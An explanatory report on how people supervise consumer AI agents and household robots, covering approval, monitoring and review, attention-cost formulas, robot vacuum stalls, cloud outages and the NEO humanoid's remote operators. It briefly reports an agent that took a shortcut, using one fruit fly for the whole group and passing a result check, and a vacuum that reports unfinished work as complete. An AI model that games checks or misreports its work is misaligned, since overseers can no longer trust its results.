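# Human oversight of consumer AI agents that act with limited supervision

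## What supervising a consumer agent involves

A consumer agent is a robot or program that takes actions for a private person over many steps, without the person directing each one. Examples include a robot vacuum that plans its own way around a flat and a program that reads its owner's email, fills in web forms and pays for things. A chatbot that only answers questions is not a consumer agent. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a mistake in a conversation often remains text, whereas the same mistake in live software can delete a file or cause an unintended transfer.

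People mostly use consumer agents so that they can do something else in the meantime. Oversight is everything a person does before, during and after an agent acts to keep its actions acceptable, and it uses up some of the time the agent saves. How much oversight an agent needs depends on how often it goes wrong, how much damage results, and how likely the person is to notice.

One example of a consumer agent is a program that does a family's weekly food shopping. A parent gives it a list and a budget. The program compares prices at several online shops, fills a basket, picks replacements for out-of-stock items, books a delivery slot and pays.

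### Approval, monitoring and review

Approval is a person's yes or no to one proposed action before it happens. The shopping program stops at the payment page, shows the basket, and pays only once the parent has tapped a button. Monitoring means watching an agent while it works, with the power to interrupt. The parent keeps the browser window open, sees the program choose last year's address, and stops it. Review means checking the agent's work after it has finished. In the evening the parent reads the order confirmation, sees that the program ordered twelve kilos of lemons instead of twelve lemons, and cancels them if the shop still allows it. An intervention is any act by which a person stops, corrects or rescues an agent. In a handover, control passes from the agent to the person or back, as when the parent takes over the browser to type in a card number.

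Each approval takes a little attention. A parent can avoid this by giving a standing permission, a one-time consent to all later actions of a kind, such as paying for any order under $150. The parent then cannot refuse a particular basket and must rely on monitoring and review. A maker can also install automated review, in which a second program allows or blocks each action in the user's place.

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) use "control" only for measures that prevent failures before or during an action, and "oversight" mainly for governance and later checks, though they acknowledge that other writers often conflate the two. Oversight can prevent harm only if it includes some form of control. For example, a warning about a wrong order helps only if the user can still cancel it. They also caution that when a system's builders leave no room for a person to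 decide differently from the machine, that person's approval gives only the appearance of human judgment.

### What the person needs in order to oversee

When OpenAI announced an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", since they could approve, interrupt or take over. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, dispute that such buttons amount to oversight. They say a person needs four things: adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of its actions, meaningful control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. For the shopping program, knowledge might mean knowing that it treats any two cheeses as interchangeable, and observation means being able to see that it has just swapped one for another. A spending cap is a form of control, and the person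 has to intervene before the van leaves the depot.

Intervention depends on the other conditions, and Passi and Singh find that builders supply them unevenly. Confirmation prompts are easy to add, but a usable account of what the agent has done is much harder to provide, so users get many chances to intervene with little basis for deciding when to do so. Full records do not solve this because they can be too long to review easily. Passi and Singh cite a run in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, worked on a trivia question about the birthplaces of American presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and auditing the answer would have required reading 7,230 words.

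Checking only the result also has a weakness, because a flawed method can produce an acceptable answer. In the computational biology laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, scientists asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent used one fly as a stand-in for the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. Similarly, a parent who looks only at the total on a grocery bill could miss that the agent had ignored a nut allergy and avoided nuts only by luck.

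Passi and Singh conclude that users should not be solely responsible for oversight. People who are given that responsibility without the means to fulfil it become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. Passi and Singh say builders should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it, explain what each setting does, and match what they show to the user's expertise, since a novice may need alerts and short summaries where an expert needs detailed traces. They say deployers, the organisations that decide where to use agents at work, should secure access to logs, define what counts as an incident, and give overseers the time, training and authority to act.

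A household has no deployer to negotiate with the maker over logs or set aside paid hours for the parent to study the shopping program. Those duties fall to the maker or the law, or nobody performs them. The fieldwork covered scientists whose job was to test agents, so it cannot show how often families would miss an error, but it does show that inspection is laborious even for people with the expertise and the time.

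### How much attention an agent takes

Research on robots offers a way to measure the attention that supervision requires. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* starts from the observation that a robot becomes less effective the longer its user ignores it. Neglect time (NT) is how long the robot can go without attention before its performance falls below what the user will accept. Interaction time (IT) is the expected time a person must then spend with the robot to bring it back to peak performance, as Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues define it in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (2005). Olsen and Goodrich prefer the broader term "interaction effort" because most of the work is mental, but time is the simplest measure of that effort.

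The share of the agent's running time that a person must spend on it is its attention demand:

attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

If the shopping program works for 60 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, the attention demand is 2/62, or about 3%. The inverse is the fan-out, the number of such agents that one person could in theory keep running:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = 62/2 = 31

A designer can improve these figures without helping anyone. Olsen and Goodrich note that a robot that drives more slowly takes longer to reach its next obstacle and so has a longer neglect time. Longer instructions can have a similar effect. If the parent writes three pages on acceptable brands, the program may run longer unaided, but the time spent writing also counts as interaction.

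How long people leave an agent alone also depends on how much they trust it. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood initially measured neglect time by giving simulated robots random goals and timing how long they made progress. These times were far longer than the neglect times in actual use. People redirected a robot early when they saw trouble coming, or gave it short, safe goals because they doubted it could manage more. A neglect time measured in a manufacturer's laboratory is therefore likely to be longer than the one an owner gets, at least while the owner is still nervous. Olsen and Wood also break interaction time into parts, including the time it takes to recall what the robot was doing and what its problem is. A parent who has spent the afternoon on something else also has to recall what the agent was doing before answering its question about cheese.

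Both formulas assume that help arrives as soon as the neglect time runs out. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of people supervising drones, add the missing term, the wait time (WT) between the moment a vehicle needs attention and the moment it gets some:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Vehicles wait when the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed a problem. In a simulation with four drones, accounting for these waits reduced the predicted number of vehicles an operator could handle by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems were the main cause. In a highly automated version, where operators dealt only with exceptions, the predicted number was still 36% lower. These operators were sitting at the displays, with the mission as their task.

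The user of a consumer agent may be in another building when it needs help. Suppose the shopping program stalls after an hour because oat milk has run out and it has no rule for a replacement. The parent sees the message three hours later and resolves the problem in 2 minutes. The formula still gives an attention demand of 3%, but the program worked for only 60 of the 242 minutes, about a quarter, and the 180-minute wait reduces the fan-out from 31 to roughly 1.3. A robot vacuum stuck under a sofa can lose an afternoon in the same way. The wait does more damage when an agent goes wrong but keeps acting.

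### When an agent should ask

A message to the parent's phone can shorten the wait or prevent an error, but every message takes attention. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analyzes this trade-off for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to enter meetings in the calendar. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted an appointment. It did nothing if the probability was below one threshold, acted if it was above a higher one, and asked the user if it was in between. The thresholds depended on how good or bad each outcome would be for the user, so they could change with the situation. An unwanted action is more annoying to someone concentrating on other work, for example, so the program should be surer before acting then.

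Similar reasoning yields a rule for approvals. Let *p* be the probability that a proposed action is wrong, *H* the harm if it goes through, *k* the catch rate (the share of wrong actions that the reviewer notices and blocks) and *c* the cost of the interruption. If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *H*. If it asks, the user pays *c* and still suffers the errors that slip past, so the expected loss is *c* + *p* × (1 − *k*) × *H*. Asking is the cheaper course when

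*p* × *k* × *H* > *c*

Suppose an error by the shopping program costs $200, the price of a fresh-food order that arrives while the family is on holiday. The parent catches half of such errors. Reading each request takes 30 seconds, which costs about $0.17 at $20 an hour.

| Error rate | Harm | Catch rate | Expected harm avoided | Cost of asking | Does asking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200 | 50% | $1.00 | $0.17 | Yes |
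| 0.1% | $200 | 50% | $0.10 | $0.17 | No |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | 50% | $1.00 | $0.17 | Yes |
| 1% | $200 | 5% | $0.10 | $0.17 | No |

With a $200 order and a 50% catch rate, asking stops being worthwhile once the agent's error rate falls below about one in 600. A better agent should therefore ask less often about ordinary purchases but keep asking about large or irreversible ones. Questions also lose value when the user barely checks them, as in the last row, where a parent who taps "yes" almost without looking gets little protection from being asked.

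The catch rate also depends on how many questions the user has already answered. People take less care as they answer more requests, a decline called approval fatigue, so a needless question about bananas can lower the chance of catching a wrong address an hour later. The rule makes frequent asking look better than it is because it treats each question separately. It also leaves out false alarms, in which the user blocks a correct action, and assumes that harm is permanent, although a later review can sometimes undo an error with less effort than approval takes to prevent it.

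Waiting for an answer adds to the cost of asking. If each hour of delay costs the family 50 cents and the parent takes two hours to reply, asking costs $1.17, which is more than it saves even at a 1% error rate. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model of several agents that share one person, who is only sometimes available. The agents lack information that they can look for in old records or request from the person. The model includes separate costs for notifying the person, taking up their time and delaying the task. In the model, an agent with other work to do can be better off asking earlier, because it can work while it waits. The shopping program should therefore ask about the birthday cake at the start and fill the rest of the basket in the meantime. If it finds last year's cake among the old orders, it can withdraw the question.

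The policy that Wang and colleagues propose cut total cost by 18% to 31% on average in 864 synthetic cases, compared with three common rules for when to ask. Their model is built on the assumption that every human answer is correct. This is reasonable for a question about cake, which the parent can settle by stating a preference, but much less reasonable for a request to approve a basket of forty items.

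Long tasks also require deciding when to check the agent's work. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 30 steps. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (*When Should Users Check?*, 2025) watched eight people use commercial agents for jobs such as booking travel and filling a shopping cart. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, they typically went back through the whole history to find the first faulty step, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. But one participant would rather have done the job alone than check every step.

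Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that compares the time each check takes with the expected time for tracing and redoing errors. In a test with 48 people, 81% preferred the model's scheduled intermediate checks to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time. The agents in that test were simulations with fixed error rates, and the participants were there to supervise them. The model also assumes that a check always reveals an error, but participants failed to identify an error in 5 of the 40 trials with real agents.

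### Why reliable agents are hard to watch

At an error rate of 0.1%, asking the user about a $200 order costs more than it saves. The user can still monitor the agent and review its work, but people are poor at monitoring things that seldom fail. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of industrial plants automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Citing Norman Mackworth's 1950 vigilance studies, she wrote that even a highly motivated person can keep effective visual attention for only about half an hour when very little happens. A shopping agent that gets 999 orders in 1,000 right would, at one order a week, make a mistake about once in nineteen years. Passi and Singh likewise argue that a present-day agent that works nearly all the time invites complacency and can be harder to oversee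 than one that fails often.

Bainbridge found a problem with each of the usual remedies. An alarm can monitor the system, but someone must notice when the alarm breaks. Operators who are made to keep a log can write down numbers without taking them in. Skills fade without use, so the most successful systems, which seldom need a human, may require the most spending on training. She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it is out of control, and concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously". A shopping program hides its failures if it replaces every missing item with something vaguely similar without telling the user.

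The operators Bainbridge described worked in shifts and had training, alarms and a supervisor to call, advantages that a parent lacks. Some came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the process was doing before they took control. The parent gets a notification between two meetings and doesn't remember what the program was about to do. But the parent knows things that no control room would have on file, such as which grandparent is coming on Sunday and what she won't eat. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which looks back at Bainbridge's paper, defends this human contribution, arguing that human variability is an indispensable asset that designers too often treat as a liability.

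Stopping an agent also causes fewer problems at home. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown for any process that is simple and inexpensive to shut down. She considered cases harder when somebody has to stabilise the system first, as with an aircraft in flight. A shopping program can stop and wait for the parent whenever it is unsure, because an abandoned basket harms nobody. Stopping no longer helps once the money has gone or the file is deleted, and it would not be enough for a robot carrying hot oil across a kitchen.

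## Robot vacuums and other household machines that stall

Robot vacuums have been in homes since the early 2000s. The first big success was the Roomba, which the American company iRobot released in 2002. A vacuum that goes wrong usually does little damage, but it often stalls, meaning that it stops and can't finish or recover until its owner helps.

### Nine households with a Roomba

*Living with a Vacuum Cleaning Robot* (Fink, Bauwens and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of nine households around Lausanne, Switzerland, that were given Roombas in 2011. The researchers visited each household up to five times over six months, interviewed its members and asked them to keep cleaning diaries. By the end, three households had made the robot part of their routine, four used it occasionally but would not have bought one, and two had stopped using it. The researchers were surprised that so few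 households adopted the robot, because they had recruited only people interested in having one.

*Lessons learned from robotic vacuum cleaners entering the home ecosystem* (Vaussard, Fink and colleagues, 2013) describes the same nine homes but says that six households stopped using the robot after a while. The higher figure apparently includes the four occasional users. One of them, a 71-year-old woman, had in fact stopped completely after about three months.

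One of the three adopters was a man of 40 who lived alone and had relied on a monthly phone alert to vacuum. In the first days he often came home from work to find the robot stuck somewhere. Each time he worked out the cause and fixed it, and after a week he considered his flat "Roomba-safe". He then ran the robot daily. For the whole six months, he lifted the coffee table onto the sofa and put the chairs away before each run.

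Most of the others lost interest for reasons other than stalls. Six of the nine households didn't find the robot useful, because their homes were no cleaner or they saved no time. In two homes, door sills confined it to one room, and in others the charging station's cable didn't reach a socket. One family wanted to run it downstairs at night, but the noise woke the parents upstairs.

Households that distrusted their robot vacuum made extra work for themselves. These Roombas moved about at random, and eight households found their behaviour stupid and impossible to understand. Vaussard and colleagues report that six were afraid to let the robot clean while they were out, so somebody had to stay at home with a machine whose noise annoyed nearly everyone. People also stopped the robot early. Of the 141 runs with a recorded length, a third lasted 15 minutes or less. One mother gave the robot five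 minutes in a spacious living room, carried it to another room, and was then disappointed that the living room was still partly dirty. Olsen and Wood saw people do the same with simulated robots, redirecting them before the robots had failed.

Most households also unplugged the charging station between runs to save electricity, so the robot could not start on a schedule. Someone had to switch it on and watch it, even though it could work alone.

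### What maps and cameras have changed

In laboratory tests, Vaussard and colleagues ran seven robots through a mock two-room flat of 15.5 square metres. Three moved at random and four built a map as they went. Even the slowest mapping robot finished three times faster on average than the random ones. A robot with a map can also calculate when it has covered the floor and return to its dock, whereas the random robots often kept going long after they had stopped reaching new areas. However, two of the mapping robots missed a gap beside the sofa in half of their runs. The tests also didn't cover furniture being moved, as happens in homes with children.

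Robot vacuums that map with a laser now cost as little as $200 to $300. Many more expensive models also have cameras and software that recognises common obstacles, so they can pass close to a shoe but keep well away from dog mess. The product-testing company RTINGS added tests of these abilities in 2025 and retested 35 popular models (Jakab, 2025, *Test Bench 1.0 Changelog*).

*Obstacle Avoidance* (Lanctot, 2025) describes an RTINGS test that spreads nine hazards, including shoes, socks, cables, a steel pet bowl and fake pet waste, over a half-carpeted room. Testers count how many hazards the robot avoids and how often a person has to step in, and any contact with the pet waste counts as an intervention. They run the test three times and score only the worst run. This is sensible for a machine that works alone, because an owner who is out cannot choose which run they get.

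A companion test uses larger objects, including a tasselled rug, a floor-length mirror and a coat rack whose sloping legs can lift a robot's wheels off the ground. Jakab (2025), in *Household Adaptability*, writes that robot vacuum navigation "still isn't a solved problem". Expensive sensors don't guarantee a good result. The Roomba i4, which has a relatively simple mapping system, scored very well because it moved slowly and carefully around the furniture.

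Vacuum Wars, another testing outlet, found in mid-2025 that most robots failed at least one of its five obstacle tests. The Roborock Saros 10R passed all five. Its successor is worse at avoiding obstacles, according to RTINGS' *Roborock Saros 20 Robot Vacuum Review* (2026). The newer robot often needs help on carpet and can't be trusted around pet waste, which the older one avoided consistently. Since the two have the same hardware, RTINGS thinks software most likely explains the difference. A buyer therefore can't assume that a newer model, even one from the same maker, will need less supervision.

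Obstacle recognition has also replaced some stalls with missed patches of floor. The Saros 20 classifies dining chairs as furniture that could trap it, so it cleans around the table and leaves the crumbs underneath. If the owner turns obstacle avoidance off, the robot cleans under the table but occasionally gets caught on a chair leg. The owner will certainly notice a stuck robot but may not notice the crumbs for some time.

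### Failures sorted by what the owner must do

A robot's error codes describe what has gone wrong inside the machine, but an owner at work cares more about whether somebody has to go home.

| Failure | What the owner must do | Can the owner do it from work? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical entrapment | Free the robot and restart it | No |
| Lost position | Carry the robot to its dock, turn on a light or correct the map | Sometimes |
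| Maintenance stop | Empty, clean, refill or replace a part | No |
| Job reported complete that is not | Inspect the floor and send the robot back | Partly, if the map shows what it missed |
| Loss of a cloud service | Use the buttons on the machine, wait, or replace it | No |

A robot vacuum doesn't always detect that it is stuck. RTINGS' testers first give a stuck robot a chance to free itself. They step in when it has sucked something into its brush or clearly can't detect that it is stuck. An owner in that situation might not get a message.

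A robot loses track of its position when its sensors give bad readings. A mirror reflects the robot's laser beam, which can add a nonexistent room to its map. Robots that navigate by camera need some light and may get lost in an unlit hall after dark. Very dark flooring can also stop a robot because it absorbs the infrared light from the sensors that detect stairs, and the robot reacts as if it had reached a drop.

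Maintenance problems are common in robot vacuums. Consumer Reports' *Most and Least Reliable Vacuum Cleaners* draws on a survey of members who bought vacuums of all types between 2016 and 2026. Among owners of robot vacuums, 36% reported hair tangled in the rollers, 21% battery problems, 15% clogs and 14% excessively dirty filters. These figures give the share of owners who ever had each problem, so they don't measure how often a robot stops.

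Self-emptying docks now do part of this work. In one of the Lausanne families, the father emptied the Roomba's bin every evening so that the mother could use it the next day. The Saros 20's dock empties the bin itself, washes and dries the mop pads and refills the water tank. RTINGS still calls the upkeep relatively time-consuming, because the robot and dock have many parts that need attention. Hair can build up on the roller quickly enough to cause trouble, and someone has to cut it out. Removing the side brush requires a screwdriver.

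A robot vacuum that reports an unfinished job as complete can be harder to deal with than one that stalls, because it returns to its dock ready for the next run. In one of RTINGS' hard-floor runs, the Saros 20 missed the edges and corners entirely. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and a stuck vacuum does so as soon as someone walks past it. A docked vacuum looks the same whether it has finished the job or only half of it, so the owner can find the error only by reviewing the work.

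### When the server fails

Many household machines depend on computers owned by their maker or by a company the maker pays. In October 2025 one of the largest such companies, Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a fault in its Northern Virginia data centres. The fault lasted about fourteen and a half hours, from 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October to 2:20 pm the next day, according to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*.

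The AWS outage also affected Eight Sleep's mattress covers, which heat or cool the sleeper and, in some versions, raise the upper body. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243*, the product reportedly relies on software on remote servers to control temperature, and beds stayed at their earlier settings during the outage. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* describes owners stuck with the heat turned up or sitting upright, and one woman who unplugged hers. All the beds were working again by Monday evening, according to Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage*. Eight Sleep's chief executive apologised, and the company said it was developing a mode for outages.

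Owners could not fix the AWS failure themselves, as they can when a vacuum gets stuck on a rug. The failure also affected many households at once, regardless of how carefully they had set up their machines.

A cloud service can also disappear for good. When the vacuum maker Neato closed in 2023, its parent company, Vorwerk, promised to run the cloud service for at least five more years. In October 2025 Vorwerk announced that it was shutting the service down, about three years early according to heise online's *Vorwerk shuts down Neato cloud*. Engadget's *Shuttered robot vacuum maker Neato is ending cloud services sooner than planned* quotes an email to customers that gave changes in security standards and regulation as the reason. Neato's robots still clean when someone presses the button on top, but remote start, schedules and no-go zones (areas on the map that the robot may not enter) depended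 on the cloud, according to Vacuum Wars. An owner who used a no-go zone to protect a tasselled rug now has to roll up the rug before each run.

Cloud dependence is worth checking before buying a robot. The repair company iFixit, in *How to Keep Your Robot Vacuum Running for Years (Not Months)*, considers it a warning sign if a machine needs a regular cloud connection to function.

### Clearing the floor is supervision done in advance

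Owners still have to tidy up before a robot vacuum runs. In *2 Best Robot Vacuums of 2026, Lab-Tested and Reviewed* (2026), Consumer Reports tells readers to pick up clothes, toys and other objects first. According to iFixit's guide, the writer's sister-in-law spends as much time moving furniture, rolling up rugs and clearing chairs away as the writer spends cleaning an apartment with an ordinary vacuum.

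This housework also replaces monitoring. An owner who predicts that the robot will catch on a charging cable can pick it up before the run and leave the house, instead of watching the robot and stopping it just before it reaches the cable. A no-go zone has a similar effect because it is a standing prohibition, which the owner sets once for every later run. The Saros 20 can also need permission, since the owner may have to mark high thresholds in the app before the robot will climb them.

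Some ways of preparing a home for a robot vacuum last longer than others. One Lausanne family bought covers for its television and games console cables, which worked as long as the furniture stayed in place. A floor cleared of toys stays clear only until the children come home. No-go zones last longer, but they protect only against hazards the owner has foreseen, and the robot never cleans inside them. Fink and colleagues also noticed that people living alone found it easier to rearrange their homes. In a shared home, everyone has to agree to put away a troublesome carpet.

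### One stall in five runs

Suppose a robot starts cleaning a flat at 9 am every weekday, when its owner leaves for eight hours. A full run takes 90 minutes, and one run in five stalls. The rate is invented, because the Lausanne papers don't count stalls per run and RTINGS puts more hazards into one room than most people would. On Wednesday the robot gets stuck on the coat rack at 9:30. The owner comes home at 5 pm and frees it in 3 minutes, and it finishes the last hour of cleaning.

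| Over the week | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Robot cleaning | 450 |
| Owner helping | 3 |
| Robot waiting for help | 450 |

The robot spends as many minutes waiting on the coat rack as it spends cleaning all week, but its attention demand is only 3/453, or 0.7%, which makes it look almost independent. Only an hour of cleaning remains when the owner gets home, but the floor is ready shortly after 6 pm instead of at 10:30 am, and the robot is noisy while someone is trying to cook dinner. If the owner had invited guests for 5:30, the delay would matter much more than the 3 minutes of attention.

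A phone message at 9:30 wouldn't help by itself, because someone has to be there to lift the vacuum off the coat rack. A flatmate who works from home could cut the wait from seven and a half hours to a few minutes, and the fix would still take 3 minutes of attention. The owner could also have the robot clean the most important room first, so that a stall halfway through would leave the study dirty rather than the kitchen.

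Clearing the floor reduces the wait but takes a lot more attention. If the owner spends 5 minutes on it before each run and stalls fall from one run in five to one in twenty, the average wait drops from 450 minutes a week to about 113. The owner's time rises from 3 minutes to nearly 26, and the attention demand from 0.7% to 5.4%. An owner who only wants to save effort is better off letting the robot get stuck and freeing it in the evening. Daily clearing makes sense for someone who needs the floor done by a certain time. Drawing a no-go zone around the coat rack is better than either, since it takes a few minutes once and leaves only the floor under the coats uncleaned.

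### Why stopping is safe for a vacuum

The vacuum in this example can sit on the coat rack all day because dust does no more harm at 5 pm than at 9:30 am. Its maker can therefore let it stop whenever it is unclear whether it should continue. Pet waste is the exception because stopping is safe only if the machine recognises the problem in time. A robot that stops before touching the waste leaves the owner with a small job, while one that carries on can spread it around the flat and through its own brushes.

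Other machines do harm when they stop. A boiler that shuts down in January can let the pipes freeze, and a driverless taxi that halts in traffic blocks the road. The Eight Sleep beds instead kept running at their last settings when they lost contact with the server, and a temperature that is pleasant for falling asleep may be much too warm at three in the morning. The person in the bed was asleep when the trouble began and couldn't monitor it. It would be better for a disconnected bed to return gradually to a neutral temperature and let the owner operate it from a button on its side, since unplugging it would stop the heating but wouldn't lower a raised mattress.

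A robotic lawnmower can stop as safely as a vacuum, since the only consequence is longer grass. But it has blades, and it must stop before they reach a person or animal. Many models stop their blades when someone lifts or tilts them, which protects an adult who picks up the mower better than a small animal in the grass. Hedgehogs are especially at risk because they are active at night and tend to curl up when threatened instead of running away.

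The owner can do little about this once the mower has started. At two in the morning they are asleep, and even someone watching from the window would struggle to see a hedgehog in the dark. Checking afterward is too late for the animal and may find nothing, because an injured hedgehog can crawl under a hedge. That leaves deciding beforehand when the mower may run. Some towns ban robotic mowers from running at night to protect hedgehogs. Such a ban works like a no-go zone, but it blocks off hours instead of areas, and the town sets it, so the owner can't delete it. It barely inconveniences the owner, since the grass can wait until morning. Mowing by day has risks for children and pets, but an adult is more likely to be awake and nearby.

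### What a stall report should contain

When a household machine stops, its message should state where it is, why it stopped, what work remains and what help it needs. A robot vacuum caught on a coat rack might send, "The vacuum has been stuck on the foot of the coat rack in the hall since 9:30, with its wheels off the floor. It has cleaned the kitchen and hall but not the living room or study. Someone needs to lift it off and press start. This can wait until this evening."

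Knowing where the robot stopped saves the owner from looking under every bed. Knowing the cause helps prevent the next stall, which the man in Lausanne managed only by working out each cause himself. The list of unfinished rooms helps the owner decide whether to ask a neighbour for help or get out the ordinary vacuum later. From the last two sentences, the owner can tell whether a tap on the phone is enough and how urgent the problem is. Olsen and Wood found that people need time to recall what a robot was doing, and these details shorten that time.

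Vaussard and colleagues proposed several of these elements after seeing robots that communicated through a few lights or a very limited screen. They wanted a map showing cleaned and uncleaned areas, the expected finishing time and the places where the robot often needs help. They didn't test whether such a map would help owners supervise better.

A report can also mislead if it gives a cause that the robot can't determine. If the sensors show only that the wheels are turning and the position isn't changing, the message should include only that, not a guess that the brush is blocked. Some stalls will produce no message. In the Consumer Reports survey, 12% of robot vacuum owners had trouble with the WiFi connection, and an offline robot can't send an alert. The app should therefore warn the owner when it has received no update from a scheduled run for some time, and a stalled robot should also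 show a light or make a sound.

A robot vacuum should also send its owner a report when it finishes a run. If the Saros 20 reported that it had skipped the floor under the dining table because of the chairs, the owner could pull out the chairs and send it back to clean there.

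## The NEO humanoid and handover to a remote operator

The Californian company 1X designed its humanoid robot, NEO, so that a person elsewhere can help by taking over its arms and legs. Nobody can remotely lift a stuck vacuum off a coat rack, so it stays there until someone comes home. NEO is 5 feet 6 inches tall, weighs 66 pounds and wears a knitted suit over a soft body. 1X opened preorders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month.

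NEO is meant to work autonomously on chores it has learned, controlled by an AI model called Redwood. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), 1X's launch statement, promises that from the first day it will open doors for guests, fetch items and turn off the lights at night. For a chore it hasn't learned, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to guide it remotely. 1X's product page, *NEO*, gives "Get the door" as its example of autonomy and "Laundry" as its example of Expert Mode.

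### How an Expert Mode session works

NEO's owner uses an app to choose when an operator may take control and what the robot should do, according to The Jerusalem Post. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article from November 2026, describes the next steps. At the appointed time, the owner admits the operator with a voice command or on the phone. The lights around NEO's ears change colour for as long as the operator is connected, so anyone in the room can tell that a person is in control.

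The operator works for 1X in the United States and sees the kitchen through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about the eye height of an adult. The operator steers the robot's movements with a virtual-reality (VR) headset. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* adds that the operator can also hear through the robot. Afterwards, 1X uses the session as training data, so NEO should need less help with a similar job next time.

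An owner who admits the operator gives permission for the whole session. The owner doesn't approve each drawer the operator opens, but can watch from the next room or through NEO's cameras in the app. TechRadar's *You can pre-order this charming Neo Home Robot today* suggests that watching a robot do the chores would probably soon get boring. Owners with a VR headset can also steer NEO from anywhere in the world, but they are then doing the work themselves.

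### What the limits cost

1X lets owners mark rooms as no-go zones, typically a bedroom or bathroom. Ynetnews' *NEO* describes these zones as applying under remote control. According to SMARTmania, NEO doesn't enter them at all, so it can't clean a bathroom that the owner has closed to strangers. It would be more useful to bar the operator from the bathroom but still let the robot clean it alone. Images could still leave the house, because NEO sometimes sends sensor data to 1X's servers when it works by itself. The company says it doesn't store this data there.

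1X also promises to blur people in the operator's view. SMARTmania points out that blurring hides faces but not the letters on the table. It may also make the operator worse at the job. The operator could still steer the robot around a blurred child, but might not see that the child is holding scissors or that a grandmother doesn't yet have a firm grip on her cup.

NEO is not allowed to cook at first. This is sensible, since a robot that stops beside a hot pan leaves the hob on, but it rules out a chore that many families face every day. Operators connect only by appointment, which prevents unannounced remote access but also means that nobody from 1X is standing by if NEO has a problem at any other time.

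### The Wall Street Journal's trial

In the best-known test of NEO, around its launch, the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern filmed the robot at work and looked at how much of that work still needed a human (*I Tried the First Humanoid Home Robot. It Was Wild*). According to SlashGear's *Yes, The Neo Robot Is Real*, a person with a VR headset controlled NEO for every task during Stern's day at 1X's headquarters.

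DroneXL (2025) reports that NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from a refrigerator and five minutes to put three glasses and some dishes into a dishwasher. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo* (2025) quotes a passage from Stern's article in which NEO took two minutes to fold a shirt and nearly toppled over while closing the dishwasher.

These timings are for a person controlling NEO remotely. The operator presumably knew how to fold a shirt, so NEO's hands, the headset and the walking must have caused much of the delay, and a better AI model would not remove all of it. Remote control at this speed also takes a lot of labour. If the owner could have loaded those dishes in one minute, 1X used five minutes of a worker's time to save the owner one minute, and the owner also had to book the session.

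One day at the maker's premises in 2025 is weak evidence about the robot customers will get. In July 2026 1X showed new hands, each with 25 joints and a skin that senses pressure and sideways movement, so NEO can tighten its grip when a glass starts to slip. The Next Web's *Home robots already walk* (2026) described the hands as the most convincing part of the product but called for a demonstration of NEO doing an ordinary chore from start to finish on its own.

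### NEO in late 2026

Few people outside 1X seem to have lived with a NEO so far. Customers reserved the company's first-year capacity of 10,000 robots in five days, with refundable $200 deposits. In April 2026, 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) announced that full production had begun in Hayward, California. The first robots were going to employees to test at home, and some customers would get theirs before the end of the year. In November, SMARTmania still described the first deliveries to American customers as upcoming.

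1X doesn't appear to have published the number of homes with a NEO or an intervention rate. A useful rate would give the share of chores that the robot starts alone and finishes without help from anyone, including the owner. Without it, a buyer can't estimate the robot's neglect time. In May 2026, Notebookcheck noted that 1X had not specified which functions would work fully autonomously at launch. 1X's head of product has acknowledged that fully autonomous laundry remains difficult, according to humanoid.guide's *1X details Neo robot hands ahead of consumer humanoid launch*. The site expects NEO's early value to come from many small fetching and tidying jobs.

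A technical report that 1X (2026) published in January gives the most detailed figures on what NEO can do alone. The report covers the 1X World Model, which uses a camera image and a written instruction to generate a short video of NEO doing a task. A second model converts the video into movements. 1X ran a set of tasks 30 times each and found that pouring and drawing remained difficult. In a separate test, NEO pulled a tissue from a box in 30% of attempts. The rate rose to 45% when the system generated eight videos and the robot carried out the best one.

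The model needed 11 seconds to generate five seconds of video and another second to extract the movements. Five minutes of loading a dishwasher would take 60 such segments. If the robot computed them one after another, it would stand still for 12 minutes and move for 5. Even if it got each segment right 99% of the time, it would complete only about 55% of loads without an error. These figures are consistent with BGR's rule of thumb that a task of more than 30 seconds is probably too much for NEO alone. 1X has had most of a year to improve on them. Its chief executive, Børnich, has said that NEO will do most tasks by itself in 2026, though not very well at first.

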